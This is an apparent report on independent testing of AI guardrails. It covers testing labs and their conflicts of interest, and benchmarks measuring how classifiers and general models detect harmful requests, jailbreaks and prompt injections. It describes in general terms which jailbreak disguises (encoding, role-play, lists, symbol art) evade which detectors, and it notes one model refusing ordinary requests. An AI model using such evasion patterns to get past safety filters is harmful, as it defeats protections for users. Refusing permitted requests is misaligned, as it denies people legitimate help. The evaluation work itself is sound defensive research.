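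NSS Labs plans to test agents in more depth. One of the eight parts of its method covers tool use by agents, and the company says the tests include hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Unusually, NSS Labs fits the tests to the features each vendor has publicly documented, and doesn't aim to name a single winner. This avoids marking down a specialised product for lacking functions it never offered. But a vendor that documents only its strengths is tested only on those, and may look better than a rival that tried to do more. A fair report would have to show the untested areas as prominently as the scores.

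The two laboratories answer the five questions about independence differently:

| | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the test? | The laboratory, based on OWASP's list of risks | The laboratory, which invited comments from vendors and buyers and follows each product's documented features |
| Who paid? | The laboratory, which can later sell vendors the right to advertise results | Keysight, a maker of test equipment, is lead partner; the announcements give no further account of funding |
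| Who holds the items? | The laboratory; the list of scenarios is public | The laboratory; vendors don't get "full visibility" of them beforehand |
| Who could veto publication? | The laboratory decides, but vendors can ask to withdraw | No published rule in the announcements |
| Can others repeat it? | Only roughly, from the public plan | Only roughly, from the public method |

Keysight's role is probably less of a problem than NSS Labs' links with guardrail vendors. NSS Labs says Keysight supports both the development and the running of the tests, and the quoted Keysight executive runs its network-testing business. Keysight benefits when people test more, whichever guardrail scores best. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on how to test guardrails. That is different from paying for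 a score, but NSS Labs may later have to publish bad results about companies that helped it explain what a good test looks like.

### What a registered test guarantees

AMTSO is an association of security vendors and testers that grew out of arguments over antivirus tests. Its standard mostly concerns how testers treat the companies whose products they test. Testers must announce the test publicly, disclose the funding and any serious conflict of interest, and treat all products equally. Registering a test under the standard therefore makes it harder to test a vendor's product without warning or hide a sponsor, but doesn't show that the attacks were realistic or the scores correct.

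Much of it also depends on trusting the tester. SecureIQLab signed its own statement of compliance and took sole responsibility for the plan's content. The signed page has the wrong registration number, which belongs to the laboratory's earlier cloud-firewall test and was probably left over from an old document.

SecureIQLab's withdrawal rules deserve more attention than that slip. Vendors receive their preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them. They can request withdrawal until the dispute phase ends, so a vendor can see a bad score before asking to pull out. SecureIQLab accepts these requests on only three grounds: the product is outside the test's scope, it isn't yet on general sale, or SecureIQLab decides that publishing the results wouldn't serve the public interest. The first two grounds are narrow, but the third could cover a great deal. The report lists a product withdrawn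 after testing as "Tested, not published", so readers at least know that a result was withheld.

### One published test that touches on prompt injection

In August 2026, SecureIQLab published a test of 12 cloud web firewalls. These products filter traffic to websites and to the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, and some now also inspect traffic to language models. SecureIQLab sent each one 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. Nine of the 12 products scored 100% for stopping prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. The public summary doesn't show which product got which score, although the full report names all 12 vendors.

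Nine perfect scores could mean that the detectors are very good or that the attacks were easy. When most products get full marks, a test can identify a bad one, such as the product that scored 35% here, but it can't rank the good ones or measure how much effort it would take to beat them. SecureIQLab is inconsistent about what the results mean. Its announcement describes the gap in AI protection as specific to one technique, but the laboratory's vice-president, David Ellis, lists prompt injection among the places where "attackers are moving next". SecureIQLab also kept the AI results out of the overall security score, so a product could fail on prompt injection and still be placed in the top tier.

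The false-alarm results are more informative, at least for ordinary web traffic. Of 1,452 harmless requests, four products blocked none and the median product blocked nine, but the worst blocked 275, or 18.9%. The AI part used only 35 harmless requests. A product that allowed all 35 could still be blocking as many as 8% of similar messages, which would be intolerable in a busy assistant. A product with that error rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of allowing all 35.

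### How the laboratories earn money

SecureIQLab describes its guardrail test of 18 products as non-commissioned and independently funded, but it has other ways to earn money from vendors. They can buy the right to use the results in their marketing, and SecureIQLab (2026) also offers them reprints of its reports and licences for its badges. Its website promises "Brand development through custom individual or comparative testing" to the same vendors whose products it tests publicly. In March 2026, SecureIQLab built the guardrail test into SOCx, its own platform for testing security products, which gives it another reason to want the method widely accepted.

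Selling vendors the right to advertise their results could bias how a laboratory designs its tests and presents the results, even if vendors cannot buy better scores. A vendor will pay to advertise a good result but not a bad one, so a laboratory that depends on these sales earns more when many products do well. SecureIQLab awards badges in four ranks, called Leader, Contender, Visionary and Upcomer, none of which sounds like a failing grade. Established antivirus testers make similar choices. In AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a test of software that protects staff computers, 11 of 14 products received the highest distinction, and the tester's rules keep the other three unnamed.

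There is also evidence against leniency. SecureIQLab's web-firewall announcement reports that six of the 12 products scored zero at protecting one newer type of connection. In its earlier test of cloud firewalls, SecureIQLab scored 12 named vendors on how easy their products are to run, and the lowest score was 51.5%. If a laboratory praised every vendor, buyers would stop believing its badges, which would soon be worth nothing to vendors. How strongly this risk restrains a laboratory depends on whether buyers read the reports or only see the badges.

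Most buyers probably see the results in vendors' advertising. Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced SecureIQLab's comparison of cloud firewalls under a headline saying that it "Validates Palo Alto Networks Cloud Leadership". The vendors that did worst are unlikely to write such a post, so the scores that vendors advertise are mainly good ones, even when a laboratory publishes them all.

Laboratories of all kinds also gain when companies feel obliged to get tested. SecureIQLab told readers that, from 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act would require organisations to demonstrate independent evaluation of high-risk AI systems. But the Act lets the providers of most such systems assess themselves. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Buyers therefore have reason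 to check what testers say about the law as carefully as they check vendors' detection rates.

### What the antivirus disputes showed

Security companies argued about these issues long before guardrails existed. In 2015 three antivirus testers, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew their awards from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 because it had sent them versions of its product with a detection engine turned on that was off by default for most users. The tests had therefore measured a different configuration from the one most people were running.

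A guardrail vendor could do the same by giving a laboratory a stricter configuration than its customers get. SecureIQLab partly guards against this by using documented default settings. Buying the product through normal channels would be a better safeguard, and SecureIQLab's timetable allows for that when a vendor doesn't volunteer.

The best-known dispute was between NSS Labs and CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects staff computers. CrowdStrike had hired NSS Labs to test its product privately and was unhappy with how the laboratory did it. NSS Labs then included the product in a public test. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication, arguing among other things that NSS Labs had broken their contract. The court refused, and NSS Labs published a poor rating for CrowdStrike within days.

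When the two companies settled in 2019, NSS Labs withdrew its result, which complicated what had looked like a vendor's attempt to suppress bad news. NSS Labs acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured the product with its blocking features on. The settlement terms were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far this statement reflects a change of mind about the evidence and how far it was a condition of ending the lawsuit. Either way, buyers could rely on the result for two years before NSS Labs withdrew it.

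In 2018, during that dispute, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under competition law. It accused them of agreeing to shut out testers who didn't follow AMTSO's standard, and objected to contracts that forbade testing without the vendor's permission. AMTSO denied the accusation, and the case ended without a court finding it true. NSS Labs closed in 2020. Vikram Phatak, who was its chief executive during the CrowdStrike dispute, is now chief executive of the company testing guardrails under the same name.

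The CrowdStrike result suggests that vendors should check their configuration before testing and be able to dispute errors afterwards, but Qihoo's conduct suggests keeping them away from the version under test. SecureIQLab's plan is closer to the first approach. It gives vendors several weeks to confirm the setup and allows a later round of disputes and limited retests. That should prevent a repeat of the CrowdStrike mistake, but it also gives vendors time to prepare for a published list of scenarios. Since many cloud products update themselves, people outside the vendor may not notice what changed.

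### Contracts that restrict testing

A vendor can also discourage outside tests through its terms of service. Lawyers call a ban on publishing performance results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he helped publish a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle responded by forbidding customers to publish such results without its approval. Other software companies copied the restriction.

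Not every guardrail comes with such a ban. AWS's service terms let customers publish tests of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. The customer must also let AWS test the customer's own products and publish the results, even if the customer's terms forbid it. These conditions don't burden a university, and the disclosure improves its research. A rival vendor that publishes an attack on Amazon's filter risks Amazon publishing one on its own product. A free classifier released under a permissive licence, such as Qwen3Guard, has no such clause, and anyone can run it on their own machines without the developer knowing.

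Terms for the smaller commercial guardrails vary by contract, and a business customer may have negotiated its own. No public survey of these terms seems to exist. Restrictions on testing or publishing could shape the evidence even if no one enforces them in court, because a cautious university or laboratory may leave a product out of a study or withhold its name. They would also add to the cost of a test, since a laboratory can buy a product whose vendor refuses to take part but may then need a lawyer before it publishes. Buyers have more power than researchers to change these terms. A deployer negotiating a large contract can ask for the right to test the tool and share the results, and it would be useful to know if the vendor refuses.

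### Public testers, non-profits and certificates

Researchers had been publishing tests for some time when SecureIQLab called its plan the first independent method for evaluating these products. In 2024, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released GuardBench, a large collection of test sets for guardrail models. The centre is publicly funded and sells no guardrails. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, develops the BELLS series of benchmarks, which includes *BELLS-O*. Neither organisation relies on vendors buying badges, and other researchers can obtain the test material, which a commercial laboratory has good reason to keep private.

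Testers who are independent of vendors can still have motives that skew what they publish. An organisation founded to reduce the dangers of AI may be readier to publish a guardrail's failure than its success, and academics also advance their careers by finding surprising weaknesses. These testers usually have no duty to keep testing. A grant pays for one comparison, and a year later several of the products have changed.

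The UK government's AI Security Institute has staff who attack safeguards to test them, but most of its published work of this kind concerns the private safeguards of large AI laboratories, which cooperate with it. That work is valuable, but it gives little help to a hospital choosing between two products it can buy.

Certificates are meant to come closer to what a buyer wants, which is a recognised mark that stays current. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. It covers six areas, including security, safety, reliability and the handling of data. An auditor checks the applicant's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance through jailbreaks. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. The applicant pays for it.

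AIUC-1 applies to a whole agent, including its model, permissions, guardrails and human procedures. It therefore avoids one weakness of a detection rate, which doesn't show whether the rest of the system would have stopped the harm. But it can't show how well any one guardrail performs. An agent might pass because its filter is good, or because its permissions are so narrow that a successful attack achieves nothing. In the second case, another deployer that copied only the filter might get no benefit.

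The link with insurance could make the tests stricter than most. If the insurer pays when a certified agent causes damage, careless certification costs it money, whereas a laboratory that only sells certificates loses only reputation when it is wrong. But the insurer also earns money from certificates and premiums, which gives it a reason to certify more agents. How strict it is will depend on how much of the loss it bears itself and what the policies exclude. It would take some years of insurance claims to find out whether certified agents cause less harm than others.

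Some assessments look at how a product is built and controlled. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* describes a case from November 2026. FIOR, a British start-up, sells a gateway that checks which AI agent is acting and blocks actions it has no permission to take. The company sought the assessment itself. FIOR says the security consultancy NCC Group examined 72 claims about the product, using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By FIOR's account, NCC Group found no claims unmet and one area of doubt, accessibility.

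This is better evidence than the vendor's word, because the method came from a public agency and the assessor doesn't make the gateway. It also covers a version that FIOR had released only four days before the announcement, which avoids the usual problem of results for outdated software. But the vendor asked for the assessment, and a vendor that did badly would have had little reason to announce it. The assessment also checked claims about the product's security instead of attacking it repeatedly and counting how many attacks succeeded, so a buyer would still have to find out separately how often the gateway would stop a compromised agent.

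## What do independent benchmarks find?

The Joint Research Centre's GuardBench (2024) was the first large public benchmark of guardrails from outside the industry. Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez built it from 40 existing safety datasets. It predates most of the tools now in use, and Waibl and colleagues note that it did not measure cost or speed.

Two later benchmarks, BELLS in 2025 and *BELLS-O* in 2026, compared specialised guardrails with simply asking a general-purpose model whether a message is harmful. BELLS found that the general-purpose models did better. *BELLS-O* found that the better choice depends on the task. Both come from CeSIA and share an author, Hadrien Mariaccia, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But *BELLS-O* goes against the team's earlier conclusion, so the team probably wasn't just looking for confirmation.

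### BELLS: five marketed tools against six general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five well-known tools that GuardBench had not covered with six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools were Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit, NVIDIA's NeMo and the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard. Each general model received a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

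The test started with 990 plain prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful requests. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, from malware to disinformation, with 30 prompts each. The researchers then made over 5,000 jailbreak versions. Some encoded the text or spelled it backwards, some wrapped it in a story or role-play, and a few came from a second model that kept rewording a request until it got through.

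The paper's main results table seems to have its two detection columns swapped. It lists Lakera's detection rate as 77.8% on direct requests and 66.5% on jailbreaks, but Lakera's rates for the 11 categories of direct request, which the paper gives separately, average 66.5%. The other four tools' figures also fit much better with the columns reversed, as does the paper's criticism that the tools miss direct requests. The table below makes that correction.

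| System | Direct harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
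| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed almost every direct request for something dangerous, so a deployer using either tool as its only filter would have had almost no protection against such requests. LLM Guard caught nothing in nine of the 11 categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction.

These two tools look for jailbreaks, and a plain question about making a bomb isn't one, so their results on such questions aren't a fair measure of quality. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that real filters face every kind of misuse, and that testing tools outside their niche will encourage vendors to state what the tools are for, which is a good reason to publish the results. LLM Guard detected more jailbreaks than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large did. The claim that general models beat every specialised tool rests on a combined score, in which each of the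 two detection rates counts for a quarter and avoiding false alarms counts for half.

That score is also hard to interpret, because a filter that never flags anything has no false alarms and therefore scores 0.5. LLM Guard scored 0.70, which is only 0.20 higher. GPT-4 came first with 0.93, but it had also done the initial labelling of the test prompts. Human reviewers checked the borderline and harmful ones, but the researchers concede that GPT-4 may still have had a slight advantage.

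NeMo, the best of the five tools, ran GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. It is therefore a general model in a specialised product, which supports the paper's argument that general ability matters most. NeMo also had the highest false-positive rate in the test, 18.9%, which suggests that the prompt didn't help enough.

A further experiment compared how the general models judged a prompt with how they answered it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it had separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A deployer may therefore gain some safety by having the same model check each prompt first and refusing those it classifies as harmful. This requires an extra call for each message, and the gain depends on how often the check blocks harmless requests.

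Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that none of the five tools was good enough for high-stakes use, and advised building supervision on top of strong general models. The conclusion fits the results for those tools in early 2025, but a test of five products is too narrow to support the advice, especially since it left out several classifiers built for harmful content, such as IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They did test Llama Guard 4 on the direct requests, and it detected about 63%, fewer than any of the general models.

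### How *BELLS-O* built its tests

Waibl and colleagues first released *BELLS-O* in June 2026 and have since revised it. It covers 19 specialised guardrails and 14 general models from 17 developers. It tests each specialised tool only on the task it was mainly built for, which deals with the main objection to BELLS. The exception is Lakera Guard, which is sold for several tasks.

| Task | Harmful items | Harmless items | Origin |
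|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,100 | 300 | Hand-written, public and machine-written prompts |
| Harmful answers | 1,000 | 300 | Machine-written |
| Jailbreaks | 17,104 | 1,945 | Two sets made for the benchmark, two public ones |
| Prompt injections | 462 | 1,766 | Two public sets |

For a typical category of harmful request, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from published datasets and had an uncensored model write 30. Two researchers approved every prompt, but one author reviewed only 200 of the 1,000 harmful answers.

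The researchers built the first jailbreak set by disguising 620 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones in nine ways each, such as encoding the text, translating it into less common languages, drawing it in symbols, putting it in a role-play, or burying it in a list of everyday questions. The second set combines tricks from a library of 148 but applies them to only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. All 836 of its harmless items are therefore the same sentence in different disguises, and they make up a third of each tool's average false-positive rate on jailbreaks.

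The researchers left out borderline prompts, which makes the labels easier to defend but also makes the test easier. The larger Qwen3Guard model detected 94.9% of harmful requests in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as harmful, and 82.3% in loose mode. Strict mode also flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but without controversial prompts the test can't measure how often it wrongly flags acceptable borderline requests. A deployer whose users ask about drugs, sex or politics would probably see such errors quickly.

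Some labels are debatable. One published example of a harmful sexual request is for advice on how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, which many deployers would see no reason to block. Across all systems, the average detection rate was lowest for "integrity and quality", which covers harms such as plagiarism and spam. It was 65.7%, compared with about 90% for weapons of mass destruction and harm to children. Some of those misses may reflect disagreement about whether plagiarism should count as harmful.

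### The four measurements and the paired tests

*BELLS-O* reports each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, speed and cost separately. It tests each system at only one setting. This limitation is common, partly because many commercial tools return a verdict without a score, so testers can't adjust the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guardrails (not to be confused with the PolyGuard classifier), gives this reason for not comparing tools across all thresholds, and cites the Amazon and Microsoft services as examples.

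The researchers also checked whether the differences between the leading systems could be due to chance. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two systems disagree. On harmful requests, Qwen3Guard caught 40 prompts that OpenAI's free general model gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 23 that gpt-oss-120b caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That would usually count as significant in a single comparison, but the researchers compared ten pairs of systems, which made a chance result much more likely, so they required a probability below 0.5%. By that standard, the difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b is not statistically significant.

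The split between Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen was 34 to 12, which is statistically significant. Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, has the same 92.9% average as PolyGuard-Qwen but doesn't differ significantly from Qwen3Guard. It disagrees with Qwen3Guard more often than PolyGuard-Qwen does, in both directions, so the same gap is weaker evidence of a real difference. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that two systems are equally good. For a buyer, a difference of a point or two in a ranking like this is usually too small to matter.

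### Who leads on each task

The table shows the leaders in *BELLS-O*, with a general or specialised system added where one class would otherwise be missing.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
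| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Prompt injections | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
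| Prompt injections | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

The best specialised tools match the best general models at detecting harmful requests and answers, and they respond several times faster. Several of these tools are free. Qwen3Guard's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, detected 92.7% of harmful requests, more than GPT-5.2 did. The false-positive rate of zero in the table is based on 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. The effect of such a rate on a busy service depends on how rare harmful messages are.

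Specialised tools do not always detect harmful requests well, though. OpenAI's free moderation classifier detected 74.1% of them, Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4%, and Google's ShieldGemma 2B only 18.3%. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety detected 52.9% in a single run, which Waibl and colleagues treat as only indicative. Azure's average is misleading in the same way as LLM Guard's score in BELLS. Azure detected about 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, and 74% of requests about physical harm, which correspond to the four categories its default filters cover. It detected only 7% of requests about hacking and 13% of those about violating privacy. The default filters may suit a deployer who needs only those four categories, but they do not stop harmful content in general.

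Large general models are also weaker in some categories. GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% of harmful requests overall but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, and Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 38.2% of the self-harm requests. Each category has 100 prompts, so the self-harm figures could be off by about nine points either way. Even so, the gaps are large enough that a supervisor's overall average is a poor basis for a mental-health service's choice.

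Lakera Guard's results in *BELLS-O* are hard to reconcile with the claims of its owner, Check Point. When it announced the purchase, Check Point claimed a detection rate above 98% and a false-positive rate below 0.5%. *BELLS-O* found that the tool, with its default policy, detected 89.6% of harmful requests and flagged 20.3% of ordinary harmless ones, which contained no jailbreak wording or borderline content. Check Point may have measured a different task or configuration, and a customer might do better with another policy. But a customer who kept the default policy would get results closer to those in *BELLS-O*.

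### Harmless requests in jailbreak wording

Lakera Guard, a dedicated detector, had a false-positive rate of 81.9% on jailbreaks. The median rate was 50.4% for the five dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Much of this gap arises because Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless. They do this because they want to know whether a tool recognises harmful intent.

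*BELLS-O* records a false alarm when a detector flags a jailbreak prompt whose underlying request is harmless, such as one for a cake recipe. A vendor whose detector is built to spot jailbreaks would count the same flag as correct. If *BELLS-O* had labelled all such prompts as attacks, Lakera's 81.9% false-alarm rate on them would have been a detection rate. BELLS left these prompts out of its score, on the grounds that a jailbreak wrapper makes even a harmless query ambiguous. It measured false alarms only on plain prompts, where Prompt Guard and LLM Guard raised almost none.

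The right label depends on what happens after the tool flags a message. If the tool blocks the message, a user who asks for a cake recipe through role-play is denied it without making anyone safer. If the tool only alerts a security team, someone probing the system with jailbreaks may be worth watching whatever they ask for.

The labels don't explain all the false alarms, however. One disguise places a request in a list of ordinary questions and answers, such as how to organise a sock drawer. When the request is harmless too, the whole prompt is a list of harmless questions. Lakera Guard flagged 41% to 49% of these prompts, and LLM Guard flagged more than 60%. Lakera Guard also flagged about 20% of harmless prompts that had only been translated into a less common language. It's hard to see any of these as attacks. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 rarely made this mistake, but they also missed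 over 90% of the harmful requests hidden in the same kind of list.

The general models did better because most of them could tell harmful requests from harmless ones despite the wrapper. But half of them flagged more than 40% of the harmless requests presented as structured code or configuration, which suggests that they also react to surface features. Almost no system handled text drawn in symbols well. PIGuard and LLM Guard detected at least 90% of harmful requests in that form, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ones, respectively. The other 17 systems each detected fewer than half of the harmful requests.

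Newer general models were usually no better at catching jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected about as many as Sonnet 4.5 (77.7% against 76.6%) but flagged far fewer harmless prompts (14.4% against 25.6%). GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, but it caught fewer attacks. A deployer who upgrades its supervisor to a more capable model may therefore get fewer false alarms but slightly weaker detection.

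### Prompt injection is the exception

PIGuard detected 92.1% of prompt injection attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model detected more than 69.2%. This looks like the clearest win for specialised tools, but the comparison has the same flaw as BELLS in reverse. The general models were asked whether a prompt was harmful, and many injections aren't harmful in themselves. For example, an instruction to forget the previous task and write a poem could be a successful injection, but a model that calls it harmless has answered the question correctly. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that asking the models about injections might narrow the gap.

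Results also differed greatly between the two test sets. On the first, which mixes English and German and has many low-harm injections, PIGuard detected 85.2% of attacks and gpt-oss-120b detected 44.5%. On the second, PIGuard detected 99.0% and GPT-5.2 96.0%. Most of PIGuard's lead therefore comes from the 263 attacks in the first set. Both datasets were public before PIGuard was published in 2025, so its developers could have trained it on the same items, deliberately or not.

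The detection rate of Meta's larger Prompt Guard 2 model depends heavily on the test. The model caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private benchmark. In *BELLS-O*, it caught only 22.8% on the first dataset and 93.5% on the second, with very few false alarms on either. Meta's figure may be accurate for attacks like those in its benchmark, but a deployer may face attacks more like those in the first *BELLS-O* dataset.

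PIGuard still seems the best-supported choice among the tools tested, since it is free, fast and rarely wrong on harmless text.

 It is a poor choice for jailbreaks, where it detected 72.7% of attacks and flagged 58.5% of the harmless prompts.

### The Mistral fingerprint

Ministral 3B, a Mistral model, did suspiciously well in the first run of *BELLS-O*. The researchers suspected that it was recognising the style of a related uncensored model that had generated the synthetic prompts. They use the term "latent fingerprint" for a statistical regularity in a model's writing that a related model can detect even when a person can't.

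To remove the Mistral style, they trained a separate model. They had the Mistral model paraphrase about 7,000 prompts, mostly written by people, and taught the new model to turn each paraphrase back into something like the original. The result reads like hurried human typing. For example, the new model rewrote a tidy question about spying through a home camera as one about "snooping in somebody else house".

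Ministral's score fell from about 97% to 94% after the researchers rewrote only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. That three-point drop means Ministral missed about 33 more prompts, or roughly 9% of those rewritten. A benchmark written entirely by one model could therefore inflate the scores of related models by much more than the gaps between the leaders.

The repair seems to have worked for the requests. Ministral still does 4.9 points better on the synthetic prompts than on the rest, but most systems do slightly better on them too. It is less clear whether the repair worked for the harmful answers, because the same Mistral-based model wrote all of them before a different model paraphrased them, and there are no human-written answers for comparison. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on that set. This may reflect real ability, but leftover traces of the Mistral-based model's style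 could also have helped, and they would be hardest to find in this set.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, may also have skewed the results. It selected the best synthetic prompts from a larger pool before the researchers made the final choice. When later tested, it detected 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the others, by far the largest gap of any system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Waibl and colleagues say they can't rule out that Haiku favoured prompts that Claude models detect easily. If it did, both models' true detection rates are lower than their scores, which are already modest.

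### Why the two benchmarks disagree

BELLS and *BELLS-O* mostly disagree about harmful content, probably mainly because they tested different tools. Three of the five tools in BELLS had little ability to judge plain requests, and two of those were jailbreak detectors. *BELLS-O* added classifiers trained on harmful content, including Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard and Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4 did badly in both, with about 63% in BELLS and 70.4% in *BELLS-O*, which suggests that the newer test wasn't simply easier for specialised tools.

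The two benchmarks' results on jailbreaks are largely consistent. General-purpose models offer the best combination of high detection and few false alarms, although they are slower and the best-known ones cost more.

Many of the best specialised classifiers are general language models with extra training, so they inherit general abilities. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guardrail models, found that those built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than similar-sized ones built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. This supports a weaker version of the lesson from BELLS, that the underlying model limits how good a guardrail can be. The strong result for the smallest Qwen3Guard suggests that a model's size matters less than its training.

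Neither specialised guardrails nor general-purpose models are clearly cheaper. According to *BELLS-O*, checking a million requests one at a time would cost about $129 with Qwen3Guard on a rented processor and $64 with gpt-oss-120b through a provider. If the deployer has enough traffic to process hundreds of requests together, Qwen3Guard's cost falls to about $4. A small organisation that rents a processor and leaves it idle most of the day would pay much more per request. Proprietary models are expensive whatever the traffic. GPT-5.2 cost about $1,050 per million prompts on the jailbreak and injection sets, roughly 16 times as much as PIGuard.

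General models also need some setup. The researchers gave them all the same short instruction. GPT-5.2 did best with it, getting 93.9% of verdicts correct, compared with 86.1% and 89.8% with two longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did ten points better with the longer instructions, so its scores with the short one understate what it can do. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, failed to give a usable verdict on almost 20% of the ordinary requests, often because it refused to engage with them. A deployer would have to decide whether to block or allow those messages.

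### Missing products and moving targets

Independent results exist mainly for free classifiers and general models. *BELLS-O* doesn't include Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, F5's guardrails, Prompt Security or Prisma AIRS. The researchers couldn't get access to two commercial guardrails, and some others offer free tiers too small to run the test once. A company choosing between paid products will therefore find independent results for Lakera Guard and few others. The benchmark also leaves out long conversations, attacks optimised against a particular model, and agents that use tools, where a missed attack can do the most damage.

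The tools also change after the test. Waibl and colleagues compared their content results with those from a run about six months earlier. On harmful requests, the scores of 17 of 22 systems had moved by less than about two points. Some of the larger changes came from the researchers' own software. For example, a change in how it read a tool's replies raised one classifier's score by nine points. Others came from the providers. Lakera Guard's detection rate for harmful answers rose by 7.8 points, and its false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because of an update. GPT-5.2's score on harmful requests fell by 4.3 points, and the researchers could not identify why, since they had requested the same dated version both times.

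## How do the tools perform on inputs they were not built for?

A guardrail's score on public test data often overstates how well it will work for a deployer. The developer may have trained it on the test items. The guardrail may have learned what known attacks look like rather than what makes a request harmful. The deployment may also involve languages, subjects or rules that the test didn't cover. Since any of these can explain the gap, a poor result on new inputs isn't enough to identify the cause.

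### Test items in the training data

Developers train guardrails on prompts collected from many public sources, and test sets can get into those collections by accident. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports an extreme case. The classifier's developers searched their training data for copies of the tests they planned to use. The data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a Polish safety test, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version. PL-Guard had looked like the ideal outside test, partly because people had labelled it by hand. The developers left it out of their results because a high score would mostly have shown that the classifier had memorized the answers.

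Smaller overlaps between training and test data may have little effect on scores. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports that 27.1% of a Russian test set overlapped with the training data. Overlap on the other tests was much lower, and removing the shared items changed their F1 scores by less than two points. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions one step at a time, found little sign of copied instructions. The guardrail's scores also didn't fall consistently after the developers filtered the training data.

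All three audits come from the developers, who could search the training data. A buyer can ask a vendor for a similar audit but usually can't check it. A search for matching text also misses translated or disguised items.

### A 57-point drop on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free guardrails on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from public datasets, but Young wrote 145 for the study, 135 of them harmful. The table shows the share of prompts that each of six guardrails judged correctly.

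| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

With only 145 new prompts, each score in that column could be off by about eight points either way. An error that size is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, which is probably between 49 and 65 points on prompts like these. Granite Guardian 3.2's drop could be anywhere from zero to about 15 points.

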